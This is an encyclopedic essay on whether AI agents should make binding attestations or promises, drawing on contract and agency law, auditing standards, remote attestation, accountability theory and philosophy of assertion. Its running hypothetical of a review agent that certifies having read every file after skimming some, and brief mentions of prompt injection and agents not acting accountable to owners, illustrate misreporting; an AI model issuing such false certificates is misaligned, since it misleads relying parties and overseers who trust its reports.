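# Should autonomous AI agents be allowed to make binding attestations or commitments?

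## What it means to attest, to commit and to be bound

An AI agent is software that plans and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. Businesses and consumers use AI agents to order goods, negotiate terms, review code and renew prescriptions. Some of what these agents write is worded as a promise ("we accept your offer") or a certificate ("all files checked"), and other people act on it. Whether such statements should bind anyone is a question for contract law, computer security, philosophy, and auditing and other professions that issue certificates. These fields share many terms but give them different meanings.

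Software that buys things for people is already an ordinary commercial service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a 2026 overview, describes checkout features that OpenAI and Perplexity have added to their chatbots, and an Amazon service, "Buy For Me", that sends a shopper's payment and address details to other merchants. Such software makes mistakes. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention a company whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and whose chief executive honoured the quotes. The law may have required him to, or he may have done it out of goodwill. A person who is bound must do what was promised or compensate the other party for not doing it, whether or not they still want to.

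The word "agent" can mislead, because in common law it means a person who has agreed to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* explains that a computer program can fill neither role, because it is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. The law treats the program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. US statutes use the term "electronic agents" for programs that act without a person's review at the time, but the label doesn't make them common-law agents. "Principal" is still a convenient word for the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts, as long as nobody infers that the software has agreed to anything.

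### Statements of fact and promises

A manufacturer's AI purchasing agent might receive a supplier's offer of 500 units for 40,000 euros and reply that it accepts. At another company, an AI review agent might work through the files in a safety review and then certify that it has read them all.

The review agent's certificate describes something that has already happened, and it is true or false when it is issued. It is at least an assertion, a statement that something is so. (Philosophers disagree about what else an assertion requires and whether software can make one.) An attestation is an assertion that its maker offers for others to rely on and that someone takes responsibility for. A line in the agent's working log, such as "file 212 read", is presumably just an assertion. The certificate is meant to be an attestation, but it is one only if someone takes responsibility for it.

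Auditors distinguish between assertion and attestation more sharply than most. Under *AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, one party makes an assertion about its own affairs and a different party, the accountant, examines the evidence and reports on it. The accountant should not take on the role of the party responsible for the subject matter, and that party must be identified before the engagement can begin. The responsible party must accept responsibility for its assertion and can't base it solely on the accountant's procedures. The review agent both did the reading and vouches for it, so under this standard an auditor would probably call its certificate an assertion that someone else still has to attest to.

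In technical standards, an attestation is a statement, based on a decision, that something has met specified requirements. The definition comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for product testing and inspection. The 2004 version, which Electropedia's *attestation* (2013) follows, required a decision "following review", while the 2020 version, used in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, requires only a decision. Both carry a note that the assurance does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee, so a proper attestation can still leave someone who relied on it with no claim against anyone.

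IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains that certification, in the same vocabulary, is attestation by a third party. A company that attests to its own conformity makes a "declaration". On this usage, the review agent certifies only if it works for an outside inspector; if the company under review runs it, the same statement is a declaration. In everyday speech, people say "certify" for almost any formal attestation. The label matters less than certifying authority, which is the recognised power to issue attestations that others are entitled to rely on. Any program can print a certificate, but it has certifying authority only if someone confers it.

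Attestation also has a much narrower legal sense. *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* (2009), a study from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), describes it as watching someone sign a document and then signing as a witness. The witness confirms that the signing took place, not that the document's contents are true. A court can later call the witness to testify about the circumstances of the signing.

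The purchasing agent's message is a commitment to do something later, in this case to take delivery and pay, rather than a report. Under the usual American definition, from the second Restatement of Contracts (an influential summary of US contract law, which Open Casebook reproduces), a person promises by showing an intention to act or not to act, in a way that entitles the other side to take it as a commitment. A contract is a promise, or set of promises, that the law will enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) lists the orthodox ingredients as an offer, an acceptance, and consideration, meaning that each side gives its promise in exchange for the other's. All three seem to be present here, since the supplier offers, the agent replies "accepted", and the 500 units are promised in exchange for the 40,000 euros.

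This test is objective, since it depends on what the other side could reasonably understand rather than on a private state of mind. It also doesn't require the parties to have thought about law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* quotes the Restatement's rule that a contract can form without any real or apparent intention that the promise be legally binding. A program with no intentions might therefore produce a message that counts as a promise, but the test doesn't settle whose promise it is.

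Broken commitments and false attestations also lead to different remedies. Liability for breach of contract is strict, so a buyer who can't pay is liable even after taking every reasonable care. The remedy aims to put the supplier in the position it would have been in had the buyer performed. If the manufacturer refuses the 500 units and the supplier can resell them for only 31,000 euros, the supplier can claim roughly the missing 9,000. A false statement of fact does not automatically give rise to such a claim. Fraud, for instance, requires that the speaker had a guilty state of knowledge, which is hard to identify when software wrote the certificate and no person read it before it went out. Parties can provide a contract claim for a false statement by combining the two acts. A seller who warrants that goods meet a standard states a fact and also promises to answer for it.

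### Who relies, and who loses

Besides the principal, introduced earlier, every case of this kind involves a deployer and a relying party. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the AI agent into use. The relying party is whoever acts on the attestation or commitment and loses if it fails.

The manufacturer in the purchasing example is both principal and deployer. The roles separate when a company offers a shopping agent to the public. With "Buy For Me", the shopper is the principal and Amazon runs the system. Legal definitions can divide the roles differently. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use, so a consumer who uses an agent to buy shoes is not a deployer under the Act. "Relying party" has a narrow technical meaning in UNCITRAL's definitions for electronic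 identity services, where it covers people who act on the result of those services. The broader sense includes the supplier who starts packing boxes and the manager who approves a product because the certificate says that the agent read every file.

Suppose the purchasing agent accepted an offer for 500 units when the manufacturer needed only 50. If the acceptance binds the manufacturer, it pays 40,000 euros, 36,000 of which goes on 450 units it has no use for. If the acceptance binds nobody, the supplier bears the loss, and it may already have turned away other customers or bought materials. A rule about binding decides which of the two pays for a mistake that has already happened. Both will find out about this mistake quickly, because 500 units will arrive instead of 50.

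Now suppose the review agent skipped some files. The manager approves the product, the company that deployed the agent saves some time, and the error stays hidden until something in an unread file turns out to matter. Those harmed may include customers or bystanders who never saw the certificate. In one respect, this makes the review case harder than the supplier's. The supplier mostly wants the agent's word to be enforceable, and money will usually put things right, but a right to sue is a poor substitute for someone who relied on a safety certificate being true.

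### Four things a signature can do

People often attest to facts and make commitments by signing, and one signature can serve several functions. UNCITRAL lists three main functions of a signature on paper: identifying the signatory, giving certainty that this person was personally involved in the signing, and associating the person with the content. It adds others that depend on the document, such as showing an intent to be bound by a contract. For AI agents, it helps to distinguish four functions: identifying the signer, showing consent, vouching for a fact, and accepting consequences.

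A person's signature does different things on different documents. A director who signs a purchase order identifies herself, consents to the deal and accepts that her company must pay, but she doesn't vouch for any particular fact. An engineer who signs an inspection report vouches for what he found and puts his professional standing behind it, but he doesn't consent to a bargain.

Software is very good at identifying the signer. A digital signature uses two mathematically related numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signing program computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message, and transforms it with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's program recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. A match shows that the private key produced the signature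 and that nobody has changed the message since. The signer need not be human, and UNCITRAL noted in 2009 that the same technique authenticates servers, websites and software. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents sign their actions with their own keys, so that a counterparty has evidence that a particular agent performed a particular act. But a key pair has no intrinsic connection to any person, so someone has to establish that connection separately.

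Showing consent is a little harder. The purchasing agent's "accepted" can express consent that the manufacturer gave in advance when it set the program to work. Disagreements tend to be about scope, such as whether the manufacturer's instructions covered an order of this size.

Vouching is the main difficulty, because a digital signature protects a message from alteration but does not show that the message is true. If the review agent read nine files out of ten and signed a certificate for all ten, the signature would still verify. Anyone who vouches for a fact needs grounds for it, and the person relying on the certificate also wants whoever vouched to have something to lose if the grounds were bad.

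That second demand raises the question of who bears the consequences. A program can output the words "I take full responsibility", but if DeMott is right that a program is not a person capable of owing obligations, nobody can enforce those words against it, and any consequences must fall on someone else unless the law changes. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that controls what AI agents may do, describes a similar limit in engineering. The system can decide whether a given agent may start a given class of operation but, by the paper's own account, it cannot transfer final responsibility for signing a contract or moving funds to an automated executor. Hardly anyone disputes that an agent can sign to identify itself, but people disagree about whether it can also vouch for a fact and accept the consequences by signing.

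### Attestation between machines

"Attestation" has a separate meaning in computer security, which causes confusion because AI agents can supply this kind quite easily. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general scheme. A device, the "attester", produces evidence about its own state, such as which software it is running. A "verifier" checks the evidence against known good values and a policy, and issues a result, which the relying party uses to decide what to allow. For example, a bank's computer might refuse to transact with a system that is not known to be in a good state.

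Typically, each layer of the device's software measures the next before starting it, because a corrupted program could falsely report that it is sound. Code in read-only memory checks the program that loads the operating system, and the loader then checks the operating system's core.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies this sense to AI agents. In the paper, an attestation is a verifiable claim, for instance about an agent's model version or permissions, that a counterparty can use "without trusting the issuer on its word". This is nearly the reverse of the everyday idea. When an engineer signs an inspection report, the reader relies on the engineer's word and on the engineer being answerable for it.

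It can do so only for things that a machine can measure. Such evidence could show which version of the review agent ran and, with suitable instruments, might show that the agent opened every file, but not that it read them with the care a safety review needs. Some trust is also still needed. As Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge, the lowest layer usually has nothing beneath it to measure it, so an "endorser", typically the manufacturer, vouches for it with an attestation of the ordinary kind.

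### Can it bind, whom does it bind, and should anyone permit it?

Arguments about AI agents often conflate three questions that need separate answers: whether an agent's act can be binding, whom it binds, and whether the agent should be allowed to perform it.

Under common-law agency, an actor who can't be bound can still bind someone else. DeMott points out that a minor acting as an agent can commit an adult principal to a transaction that the minor could not have entered on his or her own account. US federal law on electronic signatures treats software similarly. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes in a 2026 overview that a contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent made it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

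Attribution is the legal rule that treats a program's act as the act of a particular person, who can be on either side of a deal. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) considers the reverse case, in which the customer sends the agent. The question would then be whether the customer had authorised what the agent said, and the way businesses currently admit such agents produces no evidence on that question.

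Permission is also a separate matter. Suppose the manufacturer had forbidden its purchasing agent to spend more than 10,000 euros, and the supplier had no way of knowing. The agent would have had no permission to accept, but a court might well hold the manufacturer to the order. Permission can also be partial. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a study of agents that act through people's online accounts, argues that permission to compare products should not automatically include permission to pay for them, and that permission to organise travel options should not extend to purchases or legally binding submissions. Both principals and the businesses that deal with their agents can set such limits.

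A regulator or a profession often decides whether a certificate has effect, and it can let an agent draft the document but give it no effect until a person signs. Few people would object to the review agent writing that it has read every file, but people disagree about whether anyone should accept that statement where the rules now require a person's signature.

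## The argument that what cannot be held accountable must not certify

People who would refuse the review agent's certificate often quote a page attributed to IBM and dated 1979. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that it "must never make a management decision". The evidence for the page's origin is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, thinks the image first appeared in a February 2017 tweet, whose author said it came from internal training. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched several times without finding a copy, but this doesn't prove much, because branch offices apparently produced material that nobody archived.

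*AI decision-making*, an article by Bonderud on IBM's website, opens with the line and credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". Bonderud answers "Maybe" to whether businesses should use AI for management decisions. IBM's archive has no copy of the manual, so the credit probably goes back to the same photograph. In the photograph, faint text from another page shows through the paper. People who have enhanced the image read this text as a list headed "the computer mandate", which gives the computer whatever authority its social environment grants it and no accountability.

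The argument is worth considering whoever wrote the page. As it stands, it jumps from what a computer is to what a computer must not do, so it needs some extra steps. Applied to certificates, it might go like this:

1. An attestation deserves reliance only if someone has to answer for it.
2. The one who answers has to be whoever exercises the certifying authority.
3. An AI agent cannot answer for anything.
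4. So an AI agent must not exercise certifying authority.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that nobody should give the power to certify to something whose attestations people shouldn't rely on, which few would dispute. The argument is only about whether agents should be allowed to certify, so a regulator could accept all of it and still hold a company liable for a certificate that its agent should never have issued.

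The argument may apply better to certificates than to the management decisions on the IBM page. A company can usually see the results of its own bad decisions and reverse some of them. A certificate is for other people, who often need it because they can't check the facts themselves.

### What being accountable involves

Whether an AI agent can be held accountable depends on what accountability includes. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a definition precise enough for research on European government because he thought the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or the actor's superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

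Bovens's definition is demanding. A company that publishes its agents' logs is transparent, but it isn't accountable until a particular body can question it about them. A press release doesn't count either, because the company was free to write whatever it liked. Consequences need only be possible, but if they aren't, the actor is merely providing information. Bovens counts informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation, as well as fines and disciplinary measures.

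Accountability for a certificate can be separated into four parts. Explanation means saying what happened and why to someone entitled to ask. Sanction means that whoever was at fault loses something. Compensation means that people who relied on a false certificate recover their losses. Correction means that someone withdraws the certificate and fixes whatever made it false.

Bovens groups penalties and civil remedies together as consequences, but they can fall on different people, as when an insurer pays the compensation and the engineer loses his licence. Bovens's definition of accountability only partly covers correction. A forum can sometimes block or amend a decision, but he regards control as wider than accountability, because orders and financial incentives can direct conduct without anyone having to justify it to a forum.

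If a safety certificate turned out to be false, these parts of accountability would probably fall as follows:

| | Human professional | Company | AI agent with a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The professional explains to a court or disciplinary tribunal | Managers and staff speak for the company | The deployer explains, using logs; the agent can generate an account but has no obligation to |
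| Sanction | The professional may lose a licence, income or reputation | The company pays fines and loses business | The deployer bears any penalty; the agent has nothing of its own to lose |
| Compensation | The professional, an employer or an insurer pays | The company or its insurer pays | The deployer, its insurer or perhaps the developer pays |
| Correction | The professional retrains, or the tribunal ends the right to practise | Managers change procedures or staff | The deployer or developer changes the agent or withdraws it |

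A company can't feel shame or go to prison, but the law treats it as a person that can own and owe money, and the people who run it have jobs and reputations to protect. An agent today has neither that legal status nor a job or reputation to protect. Almost every penalty for what it does falls on the deployer instead, and the dispute is largely about whether that is good enough.

### Relying on things that cannot answer

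People don't require an instrument to be accountable before they rely on it. For example, an operator shuts down a boiler because a pressure gauge reads too high.

A defender of the argument would say that someone answers for the gauge's reading, although the gauge itself does not. For ordinary machines this is usually true. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional rule, under which the operator answers for what a machine does while it works as specified, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't. Someone who burns their house down while using a candle properly has only themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it and therefore responsibility for it.

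Suppose, though, that the gauge's maker went out of business years ago. A technician who has checked it against a reference gauge every month and never found it off by more than one per cent still has good reason to trust it. Evidence of reliability can apparently justify reliance even when nobody is left to hold accountable. The same might be true of the review agent if someone had tested it on enough reviews with known results. The agent's reliability would be harder to show, because a gauge measures one quantity, whereas a safety review can go wrong in ways the tests didn't cover.

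Some philosophers think reliability cannot replace accountability. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze argues that someone needs to be accountable however accurate a system is, since even the most accurate one may make errors. Matthias similarly remarks that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't settle who is responsible for the one that fails. Both seem right about responsibility, which matters to a victim deciding whom to blame. But a good track record may be enough for a manager deciding whether to trust a certificate.

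Other claims need nobody accountable for them because anyone can check them. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, posted a five-page mathematics paper signed "Claude, Anthropic" that gives an answer to the invariant subspace problem. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts the problem's long history. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, where lengths and angles make sense, and bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for transforming the points of a space. It is whether every such operator on an infinite-dimensional, complex, separable Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. The paper constructs an operator that maps no such subspace into itself.

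An internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it. They also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

Claude has nothing to lose if the proof is wrong, but this hardly matters to a reader. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt the Lean proof from its source files and three separate checking programs accepted it. When they removed the condition that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, the check failed.

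No program checks that the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper, and Anthropic's own files list small differences, including a factor of two in one estimate. A person has to read the formal statement and decide whether it expresses the original problem. Outsiders can do this too, and Go Check Yourself concluded that the formal statement does express it.

The same problem provides a good example of human accountability. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer. Within days someone found a gap in it. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, they withdrew the paper and promised to make no more announcements until other specialists had reviewed the work. They behaved admirably, but other mathematicians avoided relying on the flawed proof because somebody had checked it. Authorship may still require more than a correct proof.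 Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are wrestling with whether an AI model can be a paper's sole author.

So an attestation can be worth relying on even if no one has to answer for it. But most certificates are harder to check than proofs. The manager wants the review agent's certificate because she isn't going to read the files herself, and checking it properly would mean redoing the review. If she also has no good evidence of how often the agent is right, she needs someone who will answer for the certificate.

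### Answering for somebody else's work

Employers often answer for their employees' mistakes. If an employee of a surveying firm certifies the wrong boundary, the client can usually complain to the firm, and may never learn the employee's name. Bovens describes two ways this happens in public bodies. A court can hold the organisation itself to account without working out which official did what. A minister or director can also take all the blame in public and deal with the responsible staff in private. The person who did the work doesn't answer to outsiders in either case, and a deployer could answer for an AI agent in much the same way.

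The comparison with a chain of command is imperfect. An employee has to account to a manager, who accounts to a director, but if software replaces the employee, nobody at the lowest level accounts to the manager. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies of AI agents, finds that the agents and the people around them often treat the owner as the responsible party, but that the agents don't reliably act as if they were accountable to the owner.

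It isn't clear that this should worry the client, who wants the firm to stop its staff from issuing false certificates and doesn't much care how. A firm can control a program without the program having to justify itself. The agent's lack of accountability matters if it makes the agent harder to control, which is a practical question with different answers for different agents.

Some certificates are different because the rules deliberately require an individual to answer for them. Bovens notes that after a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal calls the individual physicians and tries to establish how far each one's performance met professional standards. He defends this as fairer than punishing people for the position they hold.

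Individual accountability probably also gives the professional a reason to refuse. An engineer whose employer presses him to sign for an inspection he hasn't done can reply that he would lose his licence, which the employer can't give back. An AI agent might refuse too, if its developer has trained it to, but the deployer can rewrite its instructions or switch to a different model. If only the deployer is accountable for a certificate, the only party with something to lose is the one that wanted the certificate. That might be acceptable for a company's routine declarations about its own products, but it seems a poor arrangement when the signature is meant to ensure that somebody can say no to the company.

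### Whether computers are easier to hold to account

In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley rejects the slogan on the IBM page. He thinks people who repeat it mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He agrees that nobody can, but says punishment is only a means to better behaviour, and a clumsy one, since many people behave terribly even after being punished. Engineers can correct computers more directly, by constantly monitoring a program, finding what went wrong and rewriting it. If a chatbot gives bad advice to a few of its millions of users, the company can replace every copy. Masley imagines a manager performing neurosurgery on a colleague who keeps getting things wrong, which might work better than a reprimand but which everyone would see as evil.

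He wrote partly in response to a Waymo driverless car that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers probably run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many speed away before anyone can read the number plate. A driverless car is clearly branded, so people know where to complain. Even minor bad publicity is likely to harm the company a lot, which gives it a strong incentive to improve the software. This argument about visibility doesn't depend on his estimate.

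In this example, though, Waymo receives the complaints, loses the money and makes the changes. That is good evidence that a company can answer for a machine, much as an employer answers for an employee, but it doesn't show that the car itself is accountable. On Bovens's definition, the car is only controlled, since nobody asks it to justify itself to a forum. Masley could accept this and ask why anyone should insist on accountability if control produces better results.

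Part of the reason is that people want explanations. Goetze compares two applicants for a loan. One deals with a financial adviser, and can ask for her reasons, dispute them and complain to her supervisor or a regulator. The other deals with a computer system, and may get no reasons and have nobody obvious to complain to. A modern AI agent will usually give reasons when asked, but a commenter on Masley's essay pointed out that these might be a plausible story with no connection to the system's actual computation. The commenter contrasted this with a human driver's account of an accident, which may be partly reconstructed but draws on thoughts the driver really had.

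Records made during the act are less vulnerable to this problem than accounts an agent writes afterwards. When Anthropic published an earlier mathematical result by Claude, in a post it updated in August 2026, it included both Claude's explanation of how it had reached the result and detailed transcripts of the process, so that readers could compare them. A deployer could keep similar records for certificates. The more ambitious *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) examines what an agent would need to give accounts, demand them from others and use the exchange to improve its own functioning. The paper is a research agenda, and an agent with all these abilities would still not face consequences, which Bovens requires, unless it had something to lose.

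Masley's other methods work only if whoever controls the program wants to correct it. Waymo presumably does, because everyone can see when one of its cars hits something. The company that deployed the review agent has less reason to care if the agent skims the files, since few people are likely to notice. A human reviewer under the same pressure might have scruples or worry about her licence. The agent will probably keep skimming until someone with access to it decides to intervene.

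Outsiders also have trouble verifying a correction. They can confirm that a firm has dismissed a careless reviewer, but if it says it has retrained its agent, they have only its word, which is another attestation. They could wait to see whether the agent fails again, or an independent tester could try the new version on cases the firm hasn't seen. Independent testing would meet much of this objection, as long as someone is accountable for the tester's report.

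Deterrence is another thing that punishment does and repair doesn't. A penalty can change the behaviour of people who never suffer it, because they can see what they stand to lose. Officials often anticipate a bad judgement, as Bovens observes, and adjust their policies beforehand. Retraining one firm's agent after a failure does nothing to frighten another firm's agent. (Some philosophers go further and argue that a speaker who can't suffer sanctions can't even make assertions.)

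Masley's side reasonably replies that a developer can change how a model behaves before anyone uses it, and that the change reaches every copy. The threat of prison has never changed people's behavior so thoroughly. Even if the agent can't fear a penalty, its deployer can, especially if the deployer has pledged money that it will lose when a certificate proves false. But this fear will prevent false certificates only if the deployer has enough control over its agent, and people have long disagreed about whether it does.

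### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly to blame. He starts from a common view that people are responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. A conventional programmer meets this condition because she has written every statement in the program and can inspect and correct any of them. The designer of a neural network can only test it and see what it does, because what it has learned is stored in a large table of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error after they enter service, and errors are an unavoidable part of that method.

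One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory and that nobody could have predicted its behaviour. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

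*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompted an agent can predict what it will do. It might hallucinate, pursue a goal the user never gave it, or follow instructions that a third party has planted in something it reads (prompt injection). *Agents of Chaos* describes responsibility as diffuse across owners, users and system designers when several agents trigger one another's actions. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed about who should be accountable for AI's mistakes, warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

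If the gap is real, the comparison with employers is hard to sustain, because it would be unjust to make the deployer answer for something it couldn't control. The agent can't answer for a false certificate either, so nobody would, and the case for a ban would be much stronger. Matthias didn't draw that conclusion. He thought society couldn't do without learning machines, and he wanted morality and law to find a new way of dealing with them.

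One reply is that a deployer doesn't need to predict each error. If it lets an agent issue ten thousand certificates, it can't know which will be false, but it can be fairly sure that some will be, and it chose to go ahead. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. But he calls this a different point and adds that there might have been no safe alternative.

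For certificates, accountability seems to be the main point, and a qualified person can usually do the work and sign instead. Matthias describes an exception, a program that detects lung cancer and might serve remote areas that have no senior pathologist. Insisting that an expert confirm each diagnosis would be useless there, though a false positive would still cause a patient great distress. Even then, whoever introduced the program would have to justify that decision to someone, and could probably do so.

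Blame is also only one part of accountability. Matthias mostly deals with moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. The law can require compensation from someone who did nothing wrong. Goetze mentions a 1990s proposal by the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum to make software developers strictly liable for their products, as manufacturers of hazardous materials can be. Explanation and correction don't depend on blame either, since a deployer can open its logs and withdraw a faulty agent whether or not anyone could have foreseen the fault.

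The remaining gap is in deserved punishment, which may matter a great deal when a machine kills someone and less when a buyer wants a refund. Königs (2022) thinks the worry about responsibility gaps in general is exaggerated, and puts the burden of proof on those who raise it.

Goetze thinks legal liability is only a partial solution and wants developers and users to take responsibility voluntarily. When a child misbehaves, we expect the parents to apologise, explain and put things right, even if we don't blame them as if they had done it themselves. Goetze calls this relationship "moral entanglement" and thinks the people who build and use an automated system are similarly entangled with it. On this view, they should explain the system's decisions, apologise for its mistakes and repair the damage. If nobody can explain how it decides, they should replace it, which might rule out many current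 AI agents.

This is an attractive account of how a decent deployer would behave, but a relying party can't enforce decency. A deployer could make the duty firmer by accepting responsibility, in advance and in writing, for every certificate its agent issues. It would then have little basis for objecting that nobody could have predicted a false one.

All of these replies assume a deployer whom people can find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents with no such deployer, because the owner has died while the agent is still running, or because whoever controls it hides behind anonymous shell companies. If such an agent issued a false safety certificate, nobody would have to explain it, pay for it or stop the agent from issuing another. People might still sensibly rely on the agent's mathematical proofs, which they can check, but a regulator would have little reason to give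 its safety certificates any authority.

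## Whether an AI system can itself assert or promise

People who object to the review agent's certificate usually assume that the agent asserts something when it outputs "all files read", and complain that it can't answer for the assertion. Some philosophers think that software asserts nothing if it can't answer for its output.

### Stating, promising and declaring

Philosophers use the term "speech acts" for the things people do by speaking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, use a standard classification in which each kind of speech act succeeds or fails in its own way. An assertive, such as "it's raining", is true or false. A commissive, such as a promise, commits the speaker to a future action and is valid if the speaker goes through with it. A performative changes part of the world to match the words. A head of state who declares war brings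 about a war, while anyone else who utters the same sentence changes nothing. (The classification also includes directives, such as orders and advice, and expressives, such as thanks and apologies.)

Certifying can be both an assertive and a performative speech act. An inspector who certifies a lift asserts that it is safe and, because someone has given him the authority, also makes it legal to run. Software could do the legal part today if a regulator decided that a lift may open once a given program outputs a pass. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel advise that conversational agents avoid performatives in most contexts because they lack the necessary authority. People can confer that authority on almost anything by passing a rule, but they can't make a program capable of asserting or promising that way.

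Producing a true sentence is not enough for an assertion. Someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" only to test a microphone has not asserted it, and neither have ants that happen to spell it out in the sand (Williams and Bayne, 2024, *Chatting with Bots*). On one influential view, a sentence becomes an assertion when the speaker takes on responsibility for it, which Cepollaro, Labinaz and Marsili (2019), in *Assertion and its Social Significance*, call "assertoric commitment". Listeners expect the speaker to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, and retract it if it turns out to be unsupported. If this view is right, every ordinary assertion already carries a small amount of the responsibility that an attestation makes formal.

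Chatbots do most of what listeners expect of someone who asserts something. They defend their claims, explain them and withdraw them under pressure. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to being responsible for them.

### Sanctions and the thermometer

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that language models do not make assertions. They think a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those who interact with it can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, because its outputs only have to be probable. Fine-tuning a model for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, so for modern chatbots the argument depends on the claim that they cannot be sanctioned.

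Butlin and Viebahn require sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms, and they think the norms apply only to speakers whom others can penalise for violating them. The penalty can be as mild as losing credibility. As Williams and Bayne summarise the argument, a speaker is sanctionable only if:

1. the people it talks to keep track of its credibility;
2. it is sensitive to the fact that they do; and
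3. losing credibility is bad for it, in the sense of being contrary to its interests.

Users can track how often a chatbot is right, and some chatbots may be sensitive to users' judgments because human ratings shape their dispositions during training. But Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots don't meet the requirements for assertion, because they have no interests that a loss of credibility could damage.

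Butlin and Viebahn support the condition about interests with an example. A thermometer has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People are keeping track of its credibility, and it responds. But it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything, or that pressing the button sanctions it. Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a full theory of interests. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its environment, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either requirement.

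The example is convincing about thermometers, but it is less clear that the missing ingredient is interests, because a thermometer also lacks nearly everything else that speakers have. The test also has trouble with a dying witness who names his attacker, since he is surely asserting something but has almost no credibility left to lose. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is still the kind of being for whom losing credibility can be bad. But then the test depends on what kind of being the speaker is, and nobody knows how to establish that for AI systems. Agents that now work on a task for days look a bit more as if they care about something than earlier chatbots did, though it isn't obvious that failure is bad for the agent rather than for whoever set the task.

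Almotahari (2025) reaches the same conclusion in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, through an argument about respect. People typically pass on knowledge by giving their word, which he thinks requires cooperation. A cooperative speaker is disposed to take the listener's goal properly into account and act accordingly. He calls this discursive respect, and argues that anyone who benefits from it in a joint activity ought to return it, since otherwise they are "mooching". So if language models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. He thinks we owe them none, and concludes that they lack discursive respect for us and can't give their word.

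This argument won't persuade anyone who is unsure what people owe to language models. But Almotahari also usefully suggests that models might be indicators, like reliable clocks, rather than informants. A manager could then learn from the review agent's output that the files are in order, as she learns the time from a clock, without anyone giving her their word.

### Whether assertion comes in degrees

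Williams and Bayne think the question of whether chatbots can assert may not have a yes-or-no answer. A toddler asked what she did today might say "zoo!". She may have only a hazy idea of what a zoo is, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense, but she is doing something close to what her older brother does when he says that he went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion. Children acquire the abilities behind assertion bit by bit, and chatbots may have some of these abilities, or have them partially.

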